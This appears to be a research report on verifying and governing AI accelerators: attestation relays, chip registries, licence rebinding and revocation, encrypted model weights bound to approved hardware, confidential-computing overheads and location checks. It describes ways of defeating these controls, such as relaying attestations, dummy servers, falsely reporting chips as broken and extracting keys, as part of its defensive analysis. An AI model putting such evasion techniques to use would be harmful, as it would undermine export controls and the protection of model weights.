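Suppose a bank has registered chip 40758, and an impostor has a genuine processor at home with the ID 51362. The impostor can download the bank's certificate, which is public, and present it with a genuine report from that processor. The certificate contains 40758 but the report contains 51362, so the verifier rejects the impostor. According to Sakurai, the check works even if the impostor has extracted the processor's attestation key, because the manufacturer has certified that key as belonging to 51362.

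The chip ID is public, but it comes with the manufacturer's signature, and someone who copies the ID does not get the key that goes with it. The organisation can also revoke its certificate for a machine as soon as it sells the machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer.

Sakurai ran each operation at least 200 times. The extra check added 5.2 milliseconds to verification for Intel TDX, an increase of 36%. It added 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5%, for SGX, Intel's older isolation technology. The SGX percentage is smaller because ordinary verification in that test included a network call to a Microsoft service. Registering a machine took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. The prototype also handled AMD and Arm evidence in under 10 milliseconds, although the Arm evidence came from an emulator.

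Sakurai compares these figures with the 550 milliseconds that DCEA needs for evidence from a physical TPM. The comparison is a little unfair, because DCEA's figure includes the time the TPM takes to produce a new signature, while TEE Anchor's figures cover only checking certificates after the evidence has arrived. But TEE Anchor avoids the TPM's delay and any flaws in the TPM.

The prototype does not cover GPUs. NVIDIA's attestation results include a unique ID for each GPU, so an organisation could probably sign those IDs the same way. Sakurai also excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and does not specify how verifiers should obtain the certificates. The tests measured running time but did not include an attempted relay.

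Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which an endorsement is a signed statement that a specific Intel machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find it leaner than DCEA, but it does not check the host software, which could spy on the virtual machine even on a properly endorsed server. They think this may be acceptable in an ordinary cloud, where one company owns the server and runs the host. TEE Anchor has the same limitation, since matching a chip ID does not check the host software.

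### Lists of approved chips

*SGXIO* (2017), an earlier design for Intel processors, states the general requirement that, to stop a relay, the checker must know beforehand which key belongs to the intended computer. A list of approved chips can supply that knowledge.

Google already operates a public registry of the IDs of the processors in its confidential-computing hosts. A verifier takes the ID from the certificate that accompanies a quote and looks it up with a single request. Flashbots, the research organisation where several of DCEA's designers work, has added this lookup to its verification software. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial for customers, describes a second check that ties the quote to a particular virtual machine. The registry covers only Google's machines, and Flashbots would prefer a scheme that any provider could use.

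The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a database shared by several organisations. Sakurai describes it as a signed register that links chip IDs to physical locations and lets members add entries but not change old ones. A new entry needs a majority vote and costly evidence, such as a member's visit to the machine or a tamper-evident radio tag. Sakurai considers the expense a drawback, but for states that distrust one another, a register that depends on several witnesses may be worth more than a cheap certificate from the owner.

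The verifier has to count distinct device keys as well as check that each answer came from a listed GPU. Suppose a company registered 1,000 GPUs and now has only 900. If the verifier only checks answers against the list, 100 of the remaining GPUs can answer twice and the total will still be 1,000. Counting distinct keys would give 900.

A relay during registration would also put the wrong chip on the list, and every later check would then accept that chip. Sakurai avoids this by assuming that the organisation collects the evidence from its own machines on a secure site. A regulator registering somebody else's GPUs could not assume that. It might send an inspector to handle each chip, or compare the device keys with the manufacturer's records of which chips it shipped.

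### Limits on response time

A relayed reply takes longer than a direct one because the relay has to send the question to another machine and bring back the answer. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach include time limits among DCEA's defences because the delay from a long detour should be noticeable.

In practice, variation in the time a TPM takes to sign can hide the detour. Suppose a TPM usually takes 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence, but this varies by 50 milliseconds between attempts. At the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a signal could travel 7,500 kilometres and back in those 50 milliseconds. A verifier that accepted the slower direct replies would also accept some relayed from another continent. Real networks are slower than light, which helps the verifier, but their delays also vary.

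Distance-bounding protocols use signal delay to set an upper bound on how far away a device is. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say these protocols tolerate timing errors of only several nanoseconds, while signing times vary far more than that. The protocols also need precise clocks and special radios connected securely to the component that signs, which ordinary devices lack.

Even perfect timing would show only that some suitable device is nearby. In a hall with 1,000 GPUs, the right GPU and its neighbour are almost the same distance from the verifier. Timing is therefore better at ruling out a GPU in another country than at distinguishing two in the same room. Doing both requires combining timing with a list of keys.

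De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose involving a person in the exchange instead. The user touches a fingerprint sensor on the verifier's device and then one on the device under test. The verifier uses the first reading to hide its challenge, and only a secure component that reads the same finger can recover the challenge. A remote accomplice can't do this unless somebody has copied the print in advance. GPUs don't have fingerprint sensors, so the scheme would not work in a data centre as it stands, but it shows how an inspector's physical presence can provide something that a network cannot forward.

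### What still depends on guarding the machines

Deceiving a verifier that uses these methods costs much more than copying identifiers. Anyone can print 1,000 serial-number stickers and put them on dummies, but to pass a check that counts device keys, the owner needs 1,000 working GPUs that are switched on and connected whenever the verifier asks. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have passed such a check unless the real servers had answered for them.

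If a smuggler moved 1,000 registered GPUs abroad and kept them online, each could still sign with the right key. Nesting would confirm that the GPUs were attached to genuine processors, and a list would confirm that they were registered. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe the same weakness in DCEA and Intel's endorsements. A dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine, and it would continue to pass until the endorsement expired or the provider corrected its inventory.

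Removing the machine would also give whoever holds it the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their security guarantees. A cloud customer may reasonably trust a large provider to prevent this, but a regulator may be investigating the provider itself.

Shorter endorsements would limit how long a machine can keep passing the check after it leaves. If an endorsement lasts a year, a machine that leaves in the first week can still pass 51 weeks later. A weekly endorsement would reduce this to a few days, if somebody confirms each week that the machine is still there.

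## Replacement, reactivation and revocation

Some machines leave their registered place because somebody diverted them, but many more leave because they broke or their owners replaced or sold them. Every binding therefore needs a procedure for moving the licence or key to other hardware, called rebinding. Without one, customers would lose a licence they had paid for whenever the part it was bound to failed. But the procedure also lets somebody report a working machine as broken and end up with two usable machines where the issuer's records show one.

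### Microsoft's allowances

Customers could change several components before Windows XP required reactivation. They could reinstall and reactivate XP any number of times on the same or similar hardware. On substantially different hardware, Microsoft's system automatically approved four activations a year over the internet, and customers who needed more had to telephone.

Each of these allowances left room for misuse. Two PCs of the same model could look similar enough to pass as one PC whose owner had reinstalled Windows. The four yearly activations were meant for enthusiasts who often rebuilt their computers, but somebody who lent the disc to four friends would have looked the same to Microsoft. XP did not contact Microsoft again after activation, so the company could not switch off the copy on the old PC. The telephone agent had only the Installation ID and the caller's explanation to go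 by. In BetaNews' *More on Windows Activation* (2001), Allen Nieman, who managed activation at Microsoft, said the process was anonymous and the company would not know whether an activation took place in somebody's home or elsewhere.

Microsoft later gave owners more time to reactivate after hardware changes, though it tightened another rule. At first, owners had to reactivate as soon as they started a PC whose hardware had changed too much, which was hard on anyone whose upgrade had also cut off the internet connection. According to the Microsoft bulletin that Schulman reprinted, Service Pack 1 gave owners three days to reactivate, up to twelve times per installation. This allowed up to 36 days of use on hardware Microsoft had not approved, including by someone who had cloned a disk.

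Large manufacturers activated Windows XP in the factory, so their customers rarely needed the product key on the PC's label, and people were trafficking in those keys. Neowin's *Changes in Windows XP Product Activation* reported that Microsoft would stop activating these keys over the internet from 28 February 2005. Ybarra, in *Preserving OEM Pre-Activation when Re-installing Windows XP*, expected little effect on licensed users, but an owner whose factory activation failed after a motherboard repair now had to activate by telephone.

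### When the issuer withdraws

Rebinding also requires the issuer to keep its activation service running. Nieman promised in 2001 that the activation servers would outlast technical support for XP, which ended in April 2014. Around that time, a Microsoft spokesperson told PC Matic that the company had no shut-off date to share (*When Will Microsoft End Windows XP Activation*). Microsoft later withdrew human help with activating XP and Vista, leaving the website and an automated telephone menu. Neowin's *Microsoft confirms it just killed a unique and useful way to activate Windows* reports that Microsoft ended all telephone activation of Windows on 3 December 2025, and describes official activation of old versions as "virtually impossible" from then on.

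In reply to *Activate windows xp from installation id* (Selvam, 2026), a question on Microsoft's support forum, an independent adviser said that Microsoft had retired the XP servers and that the user would not receive a Confirmation ID. The adviser does not speak for Microsoft, but the answer is consistent with Neowin's report.

Copies that were already active kept working, because XP checked its licence locally. But an owner who has to reinstall XP or replace too many parts has no official way to activate it, even with a valid licence. For people who still need XP, the adviser suggested volume-licence discs, which never required activation. Volume-licence customers, whom Microsoft had exempted from the binding, were therefore better off in the end than customers who had accepted it.

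A similar withdrawal has already affected hardware attestation. On 2 April 2025, Intel closed the online service that checked attestations made with EPID, an older signature method for its SGX isolation technology. Intel recommended newer alternatives, but processors that support only EPID cannot use them. These processors still run programs, but Intel will no longer confirm to third parties that they are genuine. In 2022, Intel said that data-centre customers were moving to the newer method partly because it depended less on Intel's infrastructure. A scheme that lets customers run their own verification service is easier to keep running after the manufacturer stops supporting it.

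Accelerators under offline licensing would be worse off than either. Their licences expire, so if the issuer closed, every chip would stop or slow down once its last licence ran out, even though some would still be useful. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a working cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU that NVIDIA launched in 2017. The cluster can run a language model with 70 billion weights, and its owners get no support from the manufacturer.

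An issuer that was closing could sign a final licence with no limit. This would protect the owners but end any control over the chips, including those held by people who should not have them. A law could instead require a successor to take over the signing key. Either arrangement is best settled before the chips go on sale, since owners would have little bargaining power afterwards.

### How often accelerators need replacing

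Failures are routine in large clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, estimates that a training job of that size would fail every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of every 30 minutes. These intervals imply 48 to 80 failures a day, most of which do not require a new GPU.

*DumpsterCluster* counted the parts replaced in a cluster over one year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or something similar. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU in 128 is a yearly replacement rate of 0.8%, but with only one failure, that estimate is unreliable, and the true rate could be close to zero or above 4%.

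Meta's data cover far more GPUs but count interruptions rather than replacements. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 214 of 678 interruptions to the GPUs' memory, computing circuits or temperature hardware. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, this is about 3.3 GPU faults per 100 GPUs per year. Replacements could be fewer, because a reset clears some faults. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes repairs at Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer. Staff there reset GPUs or restarted servers after many kinds of error, and replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to swap out bad memory.

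*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports much higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2% to 5% a month, and says the vendor had to repair many of the failures. These rates seem to include hardware other than GPUs, so they are a poor guide to how often a GPU's identity would change.

If operators replace 5% of their accelerators each year, an assumed rate that is probably high, a fleet of 100,000 would need 5,000 rebindings a year, or about 14 a day. If 1% of the claims are false, 50 working accelerators would drop out of the record each year. At the rate from *DumpsterCluster*, there would be about 780 rebindings and eight false claims a year.

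Fifty accelerators fill six or seven servers, too few for a large training run, but the worldwide total matters more. The same assumptions, applied to Epoch AI's worldwide count of 20.2 million chips, give about a million rebindings and 10,100 missing chips a year. At the speed in the earlier licensing example, that many chips could perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, in a month. Somebody would first have to collect them from many owners, so a regulator should worry most about brokers who buy "broken" chips in bulk.

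### Keeping track of the old accelerator

The issuer can easily check the replacement, because it works and can sign a challenge. The old accelerator, which the operator says is dead, is harder to check. There are four main ways to deal with it.

| Method | What it catches | Cost to an honest operator | During a network outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or witnessed destruction | A working chip reported as dead | Shipping, delay and lost resale value | No effect on the physical check |
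| Chip registry | A chip that turns up with the wrong owner or after its reported disposal | A report for every sale, repair and disposal | Reports arrive late, but chips keep working |
| Short licences that lapse | Any chip with a licence check that leaves the record, even if nobody finds it | Constant dependence on the issuer | Honest chips stop if the outage outlasts their licences |
| Certificate revocation | A withdrawn chip or stolen key that someone presents to a verifier | Lost business if the issuer revokes the wrong certificate | Verifiers must turn everyone away or accept certificates unchecked |

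Operators already return some faulty hardware to vendors. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a failure-prediction system that ran for a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Staff sent parts with confirmed faults for repair or back to the vendor, and put servers back into use if they could not confirm a fault. A regulator could require proof of such a return before approving a replacement. However, if the issuer withheld the new licence until the old part had arrived, the operator would lose computing time while waiting for the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair times on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators depended mainly on the accelerator vendor's servicing schedule.

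A dead chip also cannot sign a challenge, so an inspector has to identify it by its labels and physical features. A smuggler could put a genuine serial number on scrap, which is the same problem the Super Micro dummies raised. The manufacturer is best placed to detect this, since it can open the package and compare the chip with production records.

Inspectors may not need to examine every part. If they examine a random 10% of the 5,000 claims and can always recognise a false one, each false claim has a 90% chance of escaping inspection. The chance that all 50 escape is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Inspectors would almost certainly catch the operator that year, but most of the missing chips would not be recovered.

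*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry in which owners record their chips and locations with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale, which it estimates could be ready in less than a year. Ansari proposes tracking each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. With such records, if an operator reports a chip as scrapped and the chip later requests a licence in another company's data centre, the issuer can see that either the report or the request is false.

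But a registry cannot find a chip that does not report to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that such a system could become symbolic without routine checks. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that developers can increasingly combine different kinds of hardware in one training run, so they could supplement registered chips with older ones that were never registered. The paper still considers a registry effective against training spread over many sites, because such training is less efficient and needs more chips in total.

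Short licences are the best way to handle chips that stop reporting. A chip reported as dead gets no renewal, so an owner who lies about this can use the chip only until its current licence expires. However, a failed renewal also disrupts honest operators. NVIDIA already sells software with this kind of licence, for virtual desktops and workstations that share a GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability, but its performance drops after 20 minutes without a licence. After 24 hours without one, CUDA, the platform that programs use to compute on NVIDIA's GPUs, stops working. The check is in software rather than in the chip, so this is evidence of how such licences work in practice, but not of how well they resist attack.

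According to NVIDIA's support pages, if someone cuts the power to a virtual machine without shutting it down properly, its licence stays tied to its network address for seven days before another machine can use it. NVIDIA advises affected customers to shorten the licence period, which frees licences sooner but also reduces the length of outage a machine can survive. A clock that is out of sync with the licence server can also leave a paying customer unlicensed, according to NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues*.

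For accelerators, a combination of methods would probably work better than any single one. A registry and sampled returns suit older chips, which have no licence check. New chips could have licences that last a few weeks, long enough to survive ordinary outages. Licences could be this long because inspectors could also use the registry to notice a missing chip.

### Expiry and revocation

Revocation withdraws a certificate or key before it expires, and is the obvious response to a leaked key. But a revoked certificate still has a valid signature, so a verifier will accept it unless the verifier checks the certificate's status. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's verifier does check.

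The effect of revoking a key depends on when the check runs and what failing it blocks. Microsoft found that most pirated installations of Windows XP used one of two leaked volume licence keys. It put the two matching product IDs in Service Pack 1, which would not install on any PC that had one of them. The PC made this comparison itself, without contacting Microsoft. A pirated installation was therefore never checked if the owner didn't try to install the update, and one that failed the check could still run without it.

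A list of two bad keys is small enough to send to every PC, but it does not catch a third leaked key or an invented one. For both activation and its update website, Microsoft instead checked keys against a list of valid ones. The website's list had about a billion entries, so Microsoft had to check keys on its own servers, over a network connection.

Revocation is also not retroactive. Suppose a thief copies a GPU's device key on 1 March and the manufacturer revokes its certificate on 1 June. Verifiers that check for revocation will reject the thief's attestations from June, but they will already have accepted those from March to May. A verifier that kept its nonces and the replies can identify the signatures from those three months, but not whether the GPU or the thief produced each one. Revocation also cannot take back anything the thief obtained with the key, such as a copy of a model's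 weights.

A further problem is that an accelerator that checks its licences offline cannot receive notice of a revocation, so a revoked key keeps working. An expiry date avoids this because the licence stops working even if the chip receives no message.

The second outcome is safer against thieves, but it can harm honest owners when the issuer makes a mistake. In March 2025, Google let a ten-year-old certificate expire that authenticated Chromecasts, devices that play video on a television. Cyber Security News reported that second-generation Chromecasts and Chromecast Audio devices then stopped working. Two months later, an Intel certificate used in attestation was due to expire. Kimura, a customer whose system strictly enforced expiry dates, had to ask on Intel's forum whether a replacement was coming, and Intel issued one.

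Grace periods can soften such deadlines. Intel gives owners time to install security updates before its services mark their machines as out of date. But a grace period only helps if the owner can get the update. CyberInsider reported that Chromecasts had to stay online to receive Google's repair. In a data centre deliberately cut off from the internet, somebody would have to carry the new certificate in by hand.

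## Binding model weights to approved accelerators

Since revocation cannot recover a copied model, developers try to keep readable weights on hardware they have approved. Most do this by running their models on machines they control and selling access over the internet, so customers have to send them their data. A customer who wants to keep the data in-house can instead run a model whose developer has published the weights. NVIDIA describes a third arrangement in a reference architecture, a blueprint for other companies to build from. The developer sends the customer encrypted weights, and the customer's machine can decrypt them only inside confidential-computing hardware.

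### How the key reaches the machine

Suppose a developer lets a hospital run its model in the hospital's own data centre. The developer prepares a virtual-machine image, a file that contains an operating system and the program that loads the model. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and gives this key to a key service, which stores it and releases it according to a policy that lists the approved image, hardware and settings.

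The procedure in the table combines NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

| Step | What happens | What the data-centre staff can see or do | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The hospital stores the encrypted weights | Copy, move or delete the file | The weights |
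| Launch | Staff start the image on a server with a confidential processor and GPU | Choose the server, set up its firmware, switch it off | The virtual machine's memory |
| Attestation | The key service sends a nonce, and the virtual machine returns signed reports and a new public key | Pass on or block the messages | The matching private key |
| Key release | The key service checks the reports against its policy and encrypts the weights' key with the new public key | See that a reply arrived | The weights' key |
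| Running | The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link | Measure power and traffic, stop the service | Weights, prompts and answers |

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the operator controls whether the service runs but never handles the unencrypted weights. The developer does not see the prompts of the hospital's doctors or the model's answers, so by shipping a model this way it gives up its usual means of noticing misuse.

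The table assumes the staff cannot log in to the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers, can normally log in. Their ENCLAVEX system guards against this by giving the keys only to the approved program and by disabling the functions that copy the virtual machine's memory to a file. Attesting the processor, an H200 GPU and the program took about 1.2 seconds in total on a test system that skipped some of the usual checks.

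### Encrypted weights and activated software

Windows XP was readable on the customer's disk, so an altered copy could skip the licence check. Encrypted weights are protected by a key instead, and altering the program that reads them does not decrypt them. Suppose one of the weights is 7 and the key is 5. The developer adds them and stores the last digit of the total, 2. Turning the 2 back into a 7 requires the key, and a real 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls an encrypted model package "inert" until it reaches an attested environment.

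The machine has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, since *Confidential Inference Systems* considers methods for computing on encrypted data too immature for large models. The hardware then has to keep everyone else from reading the decrypted weights. Accounts differ on how Blackwell GPUs do this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the GPU blocks access to this memory but does not encrypt it. Yin and Wang's account is more convincing, since it follows Gu and colleagues' detailed analysis and explains why work inside the GPU hardly slows down. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes scattering the weights around the GPU's memory so that they would be harder to reassemble from a stolen copy.

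Attested key release also differs from activation because any machine in the right state can get the key, unless the policy lists particular chips. *Tessera* (2026), a design for small accelerators in consumer and industrial devices, is closer to a licence for one machine. Each device has a private key in its fuses. The developer encrypts the model's key for that device alone, in a bundle that also identifies the approved application, so another device of the same type could not open it.

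### Weights that work only on certain hardware

Other researchers alter the weights themselves so that the model gives good results only on particular hardware. The best recent evidence comes from *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which relies on the order in which an accelerator multiplies numbers by weights. Suppose a model multiplies 3 by a weight of 10 and 5 by a weight of 1, for a total of 35. If the developer publishes the two weights in the opposite order, an ordinary machine calculates 3 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 53, which is wrong. An approved accelerator has a secret key that makes a small circuit swap the 3 and the 5 first, so it gets 35.

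LLA shuffles the numbers that affect the result most in one layer of the model, in groups of 16. It also blends them so that an attacker cannot restore most of the model's ability by finding a few important ones. Shuffling 16 numbers takes 56 switches, each controlled by one bit of the key, so protecting 2,048 numbers takes a key of 7,168 bits. At that size, the method adds less than 0.1% to the model's calculations.

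Li and colleagues tested four language models with about 4 or 8 billion weights each, and the wrong key made all of them unusable. They then tried to recover the correct order by comparing a locked model's output with a working one's. Their attempts restored up to 86% of the positions when LLA protected 256 numbers, but no more than 38% when it protected 8,192. Each attempt ran for at most two hours on a workstation with one GPU, and a serious thief could use far more computing power. The file contains the rest of the model in working order, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole locked part.

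Unlike encryption, the method keeps the weights locked even in the accelerator's memory. But every accelerator that runs the same file needs the same key, so a key extracted from one chip would unlock the file for everybody. Manufacturers would also have to add a circuit to their chips.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tried to use traits of the hardware in place of a stored key. One trait was the number of clock cycles a GPU took to perform a series of additions. Two Nvidia products built on the same chip design gave the same number, so it identifies the design but not the individual device. The number has at most 20 bits, which allows about a million values, roughly as many as Windows XP's two most distinctive component hashes combined. A stronger version uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a value from tiny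 manufacturing differences between chips. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their methods provides security on its own.

*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) examines 37 proposals for obtaining such fingerprints through software alone. It concludes that no single protection yet ties a model to one device, prevents copying and works on ordinary, unmodified hardware. Other methods disguise weights before sending them to an unprotected GPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports breaking one of these, ArrowCloak.

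The company Taalas binds weights to hardware most tightly, by building them permanently into a chip's circuits. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Taalas's chips produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. Customers receive no file that a thief could copy, but the developer still has the file from which Taalas made the chip. Updating the model also requires a new chip.

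### What confidential computing costs

Encryption with attested key release needs no new circuits, but confidential computing can slow a model down. Two groups measured the effect on Blackwell GPUs in 2026 by running the same work with confidential computing on and off. In *Benchmarking*, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai used a server with eight B200s. Yin and Wang of Phala used one server with eight B300s and another with two RTX Pro 6000s. All three servers had Intel processors. Some models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

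| GPU | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| B200, four GPUs | 229-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, long answers | 1.5% fewer tokens per second |
| B200, eight GPUs | Same model, long answers | About 3% fewer |
| B200, eight GPUs | Same model, short answers | About 14% fewer |
| B200, one GPU | 8-billion-weight model, unmodified software | 34–39% fewer |
| B200, eight GPUs | Training models with 41 and 43 billion weights | 13% and 11% more time per step |
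| B300 | 120-billion-weight model, limited rate of requests | 1% fewer |
| B300 | Two models that use all their weights for each token | 13–14% fewer |
| B300 | Two mixture-of-experts models | 25–28% fewer |

Almost all of this delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, which the machine has to encrypt. On a B200, each instruction to start a piece of work took about 12 microseconds longer. One model needed about 185 such instructions for each step in generating an answer, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. The GPU's own arithmetic slows very little, and a large matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed.

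Software written for unprotected GPUs makes the delay worse. It usually prepares the next step while the last result is on its way back from the GPU, which shortened each step by about 3 milliseconds on an unprotected B300. With protection on, the transfers had to wait for one another, and the same technique lengthened each step by about 4 milliseconds. Yin and Wang switched the technique off with a single setting, which raised one model's speed from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The model reached 4,522 without protection, so the setting recovered 57% of the lost speed. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid reduced the performance loss to less than 1% with more extensive software changes.

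Software cannot eliminate the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. This overhead is highest while the model processes the prompt, so short answers are slowed more than long ones. It also accounts for most of the slowdown in training, where GPUs exchange data constantly.

Faster GPUs lose proportionally more performance because they speed up the calculations but not the encrypted transfers. The same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on a B300. Loading a model is also slow. Standard software took 287 seconds to load the 120-billion-weight model on a B300, though Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential computing.

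Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, so small differences between their figures mean little. Neither group tested resistance to attack or measured the speed of models spread over several servers, where protection prevents the network card from exchanging data directly with the GPU. Yin and Wang also found that a customer who rents several linked GPUs on a B300 server cannot yet attest the software that controls the switches between them. The largest models need linked GPUs, so their developers would have to trust the host with that software.

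### Who runs proprietary models this way

Much of what companies have published is a design or an announcement. *Confidential Inference Systems* is a design that Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents as the result of a research collaboration. It is not evidence that Anthropic runs Claude this way.

Google has gone further and offers a product. IT-Online reported in April 2025 that Google would bring its Gemini models to customers' premises, using confidential computing to protect both the prompts and the models. In May, NVIDIA announced that organisations could now deploy Gemini in their own data centres. Google Cloud advertises the service on Dell B200 systems. Customers can therefore buy it, but these sources don't show how many have. In Google's public cloud, confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs were still in preview when NVIDIA described them in April 2026.

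The AI developer Cohere documents a service, Model Vault Encrypted, that runs Cohere's models in confidential virtual machines and checks attestations with Intel's service. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the aim is to keep customers' prompts and answers from everyone else involved, including Cohere. The hardware is the same, but it mainly protects the customer's data. Manifold Labs' rental service, which was already in production, is similar. Patidar and colleagues explain that each virtual machine's disk stays encrypted until the machine passes attestation at start-up, so a server's owner who copies the disk can't read it.

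NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* makes the clearest claims about bound weights. It says that Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that Deepgram, which makes speech models, uses software from the security company Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted at regulated sites. NVIDIA is describing its own customers, so these claims are good evidence that such systems exist but weaker evidence of how well they work. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives more technical detail about a Fortanix system tested on RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, which lack the fast links that the largest models need.

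### One freed chip and one freed copy

Unlike a scheme that binds chips, one that binds weights cannot tolerate any failures. Suppose 10,000 accelerators are under offline licensing, and the owner of each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of defeating its licence check. About ten chips escape in a year, and the other 9,990 remain restricted. Now suppose each accelerator instead holds an encrypted copy of the same model, and its owner has the same chance of getting a readable copy. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one readable copy within a year is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%.

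That copy never expires and works on any suitable hardware. The 120-billion-weight model in the loading test takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The thief still needs accelerators to run it, so licensing chips could limit how widely a stolen model is used. But a flaw in one chip design could let users bypass licensing on every chip built to that design.

The developer can reduce the risk by using fewer sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of a leak per year, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 0.5% with five sites and 18% with 200. But selling models to run on customers' premises adds sites, and these are harder to guard than the developer's own. NVIDIA considers theft by the owner of the infrastructure the biggest risk for model providers. That owner also has physical access to the hardware, which chipmakers' guarantees don't cover. Someone who extracted an attestation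 key could pose as an approved machine and would need to receive the key to the weights only once.

The two highest security levels in the RAND report on securing weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise, require hardware that resists physical attacks. These levels are for models whose theft would be dangerous. Until such hardware exists, developers would do best to keep those models at a few guarded sites and send customers only models whose theft they could accept. The key policy can support this by approving only registered chips at those sites.

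The developer also has to decide where to keep the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a cloud provider's key service the most convenient choice, but anyone who took over the developer's administrator account could change the release policy. A key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and implement the attestation checks correctly. The RAND report's two highest levels effectively require the key service to run inside the isolated environment, so that the key never leaves it. This is difficult because some isolated environments have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

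Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. Keeping the service offline works well if machines rarely restart, but in a large cluster where something fails every day, staff would have to connect it so often that the precaution would lose much of its value. Giving each site its own key would let a developer cut off one customer without affecting the others, although a machine that had already loaded the model could keep running until its next restart. Separate keys would not limit the damage from a leak, because every site decrypts the same weights.

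An approved program can also leak the weights, even on a genuine machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the developer and the operator both inspect the program's source code, then build it separately and confirm that the two builds are identical, in case somebody tampered with one.

Binding weights to approved accelerators does not stop a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers, a limit that Clifford and colleagues acknowledge in their own locks. It also does not protect copies outside the scheme, such as backups or files left on the servers that trained the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside confidential hardware from the start. On the B200s, training that way took 11% to 13% longer with the recommended number format and 24% longer with a more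 compact one.

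## Verifying where accelerators are and what they run

A developer can encrypt model weights so that they open only on approved accelerators, but the approval usually holds wherever those accelerators are and whoever is using them. A government that enforces export controls or a treaty on large training runs also needs to know whether a chip is genuine, where it is, who is using it and what it is computing. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald similarly distinguish "end-location" verification from "end-user" verification, which concerns who acquires or uses the computing power, and from "end-use" verification, which concerns what they do with it.

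Each mechanism covers only some of these questions.

| Question | Licence activation | Attestation | Ping-based location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Not by itself; the licence matches a description or an ID number | Yes, while the device key stays secret | Yes, on the same condition, because the chip signs its answer |
| Where is it? | No | No | Within some distance of a server |
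| Who is using it? | At most, who requested the licence | No | No |
| What is it computing? | At most, how much, if the licence has a meter | Which firmware it loaded and, with extra software, which program | No |

### Turning a delay into a distance

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to return a signed response to a nonce. The server uses only its own clock, so the chip's owner can't change the measurement by resetting the chip's clock.

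Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If an answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the nonce, the signals have covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. As a formula:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Radio signals are faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a verifier who wants a limit that holds however fast the connection is should use 1,500 kilometres.

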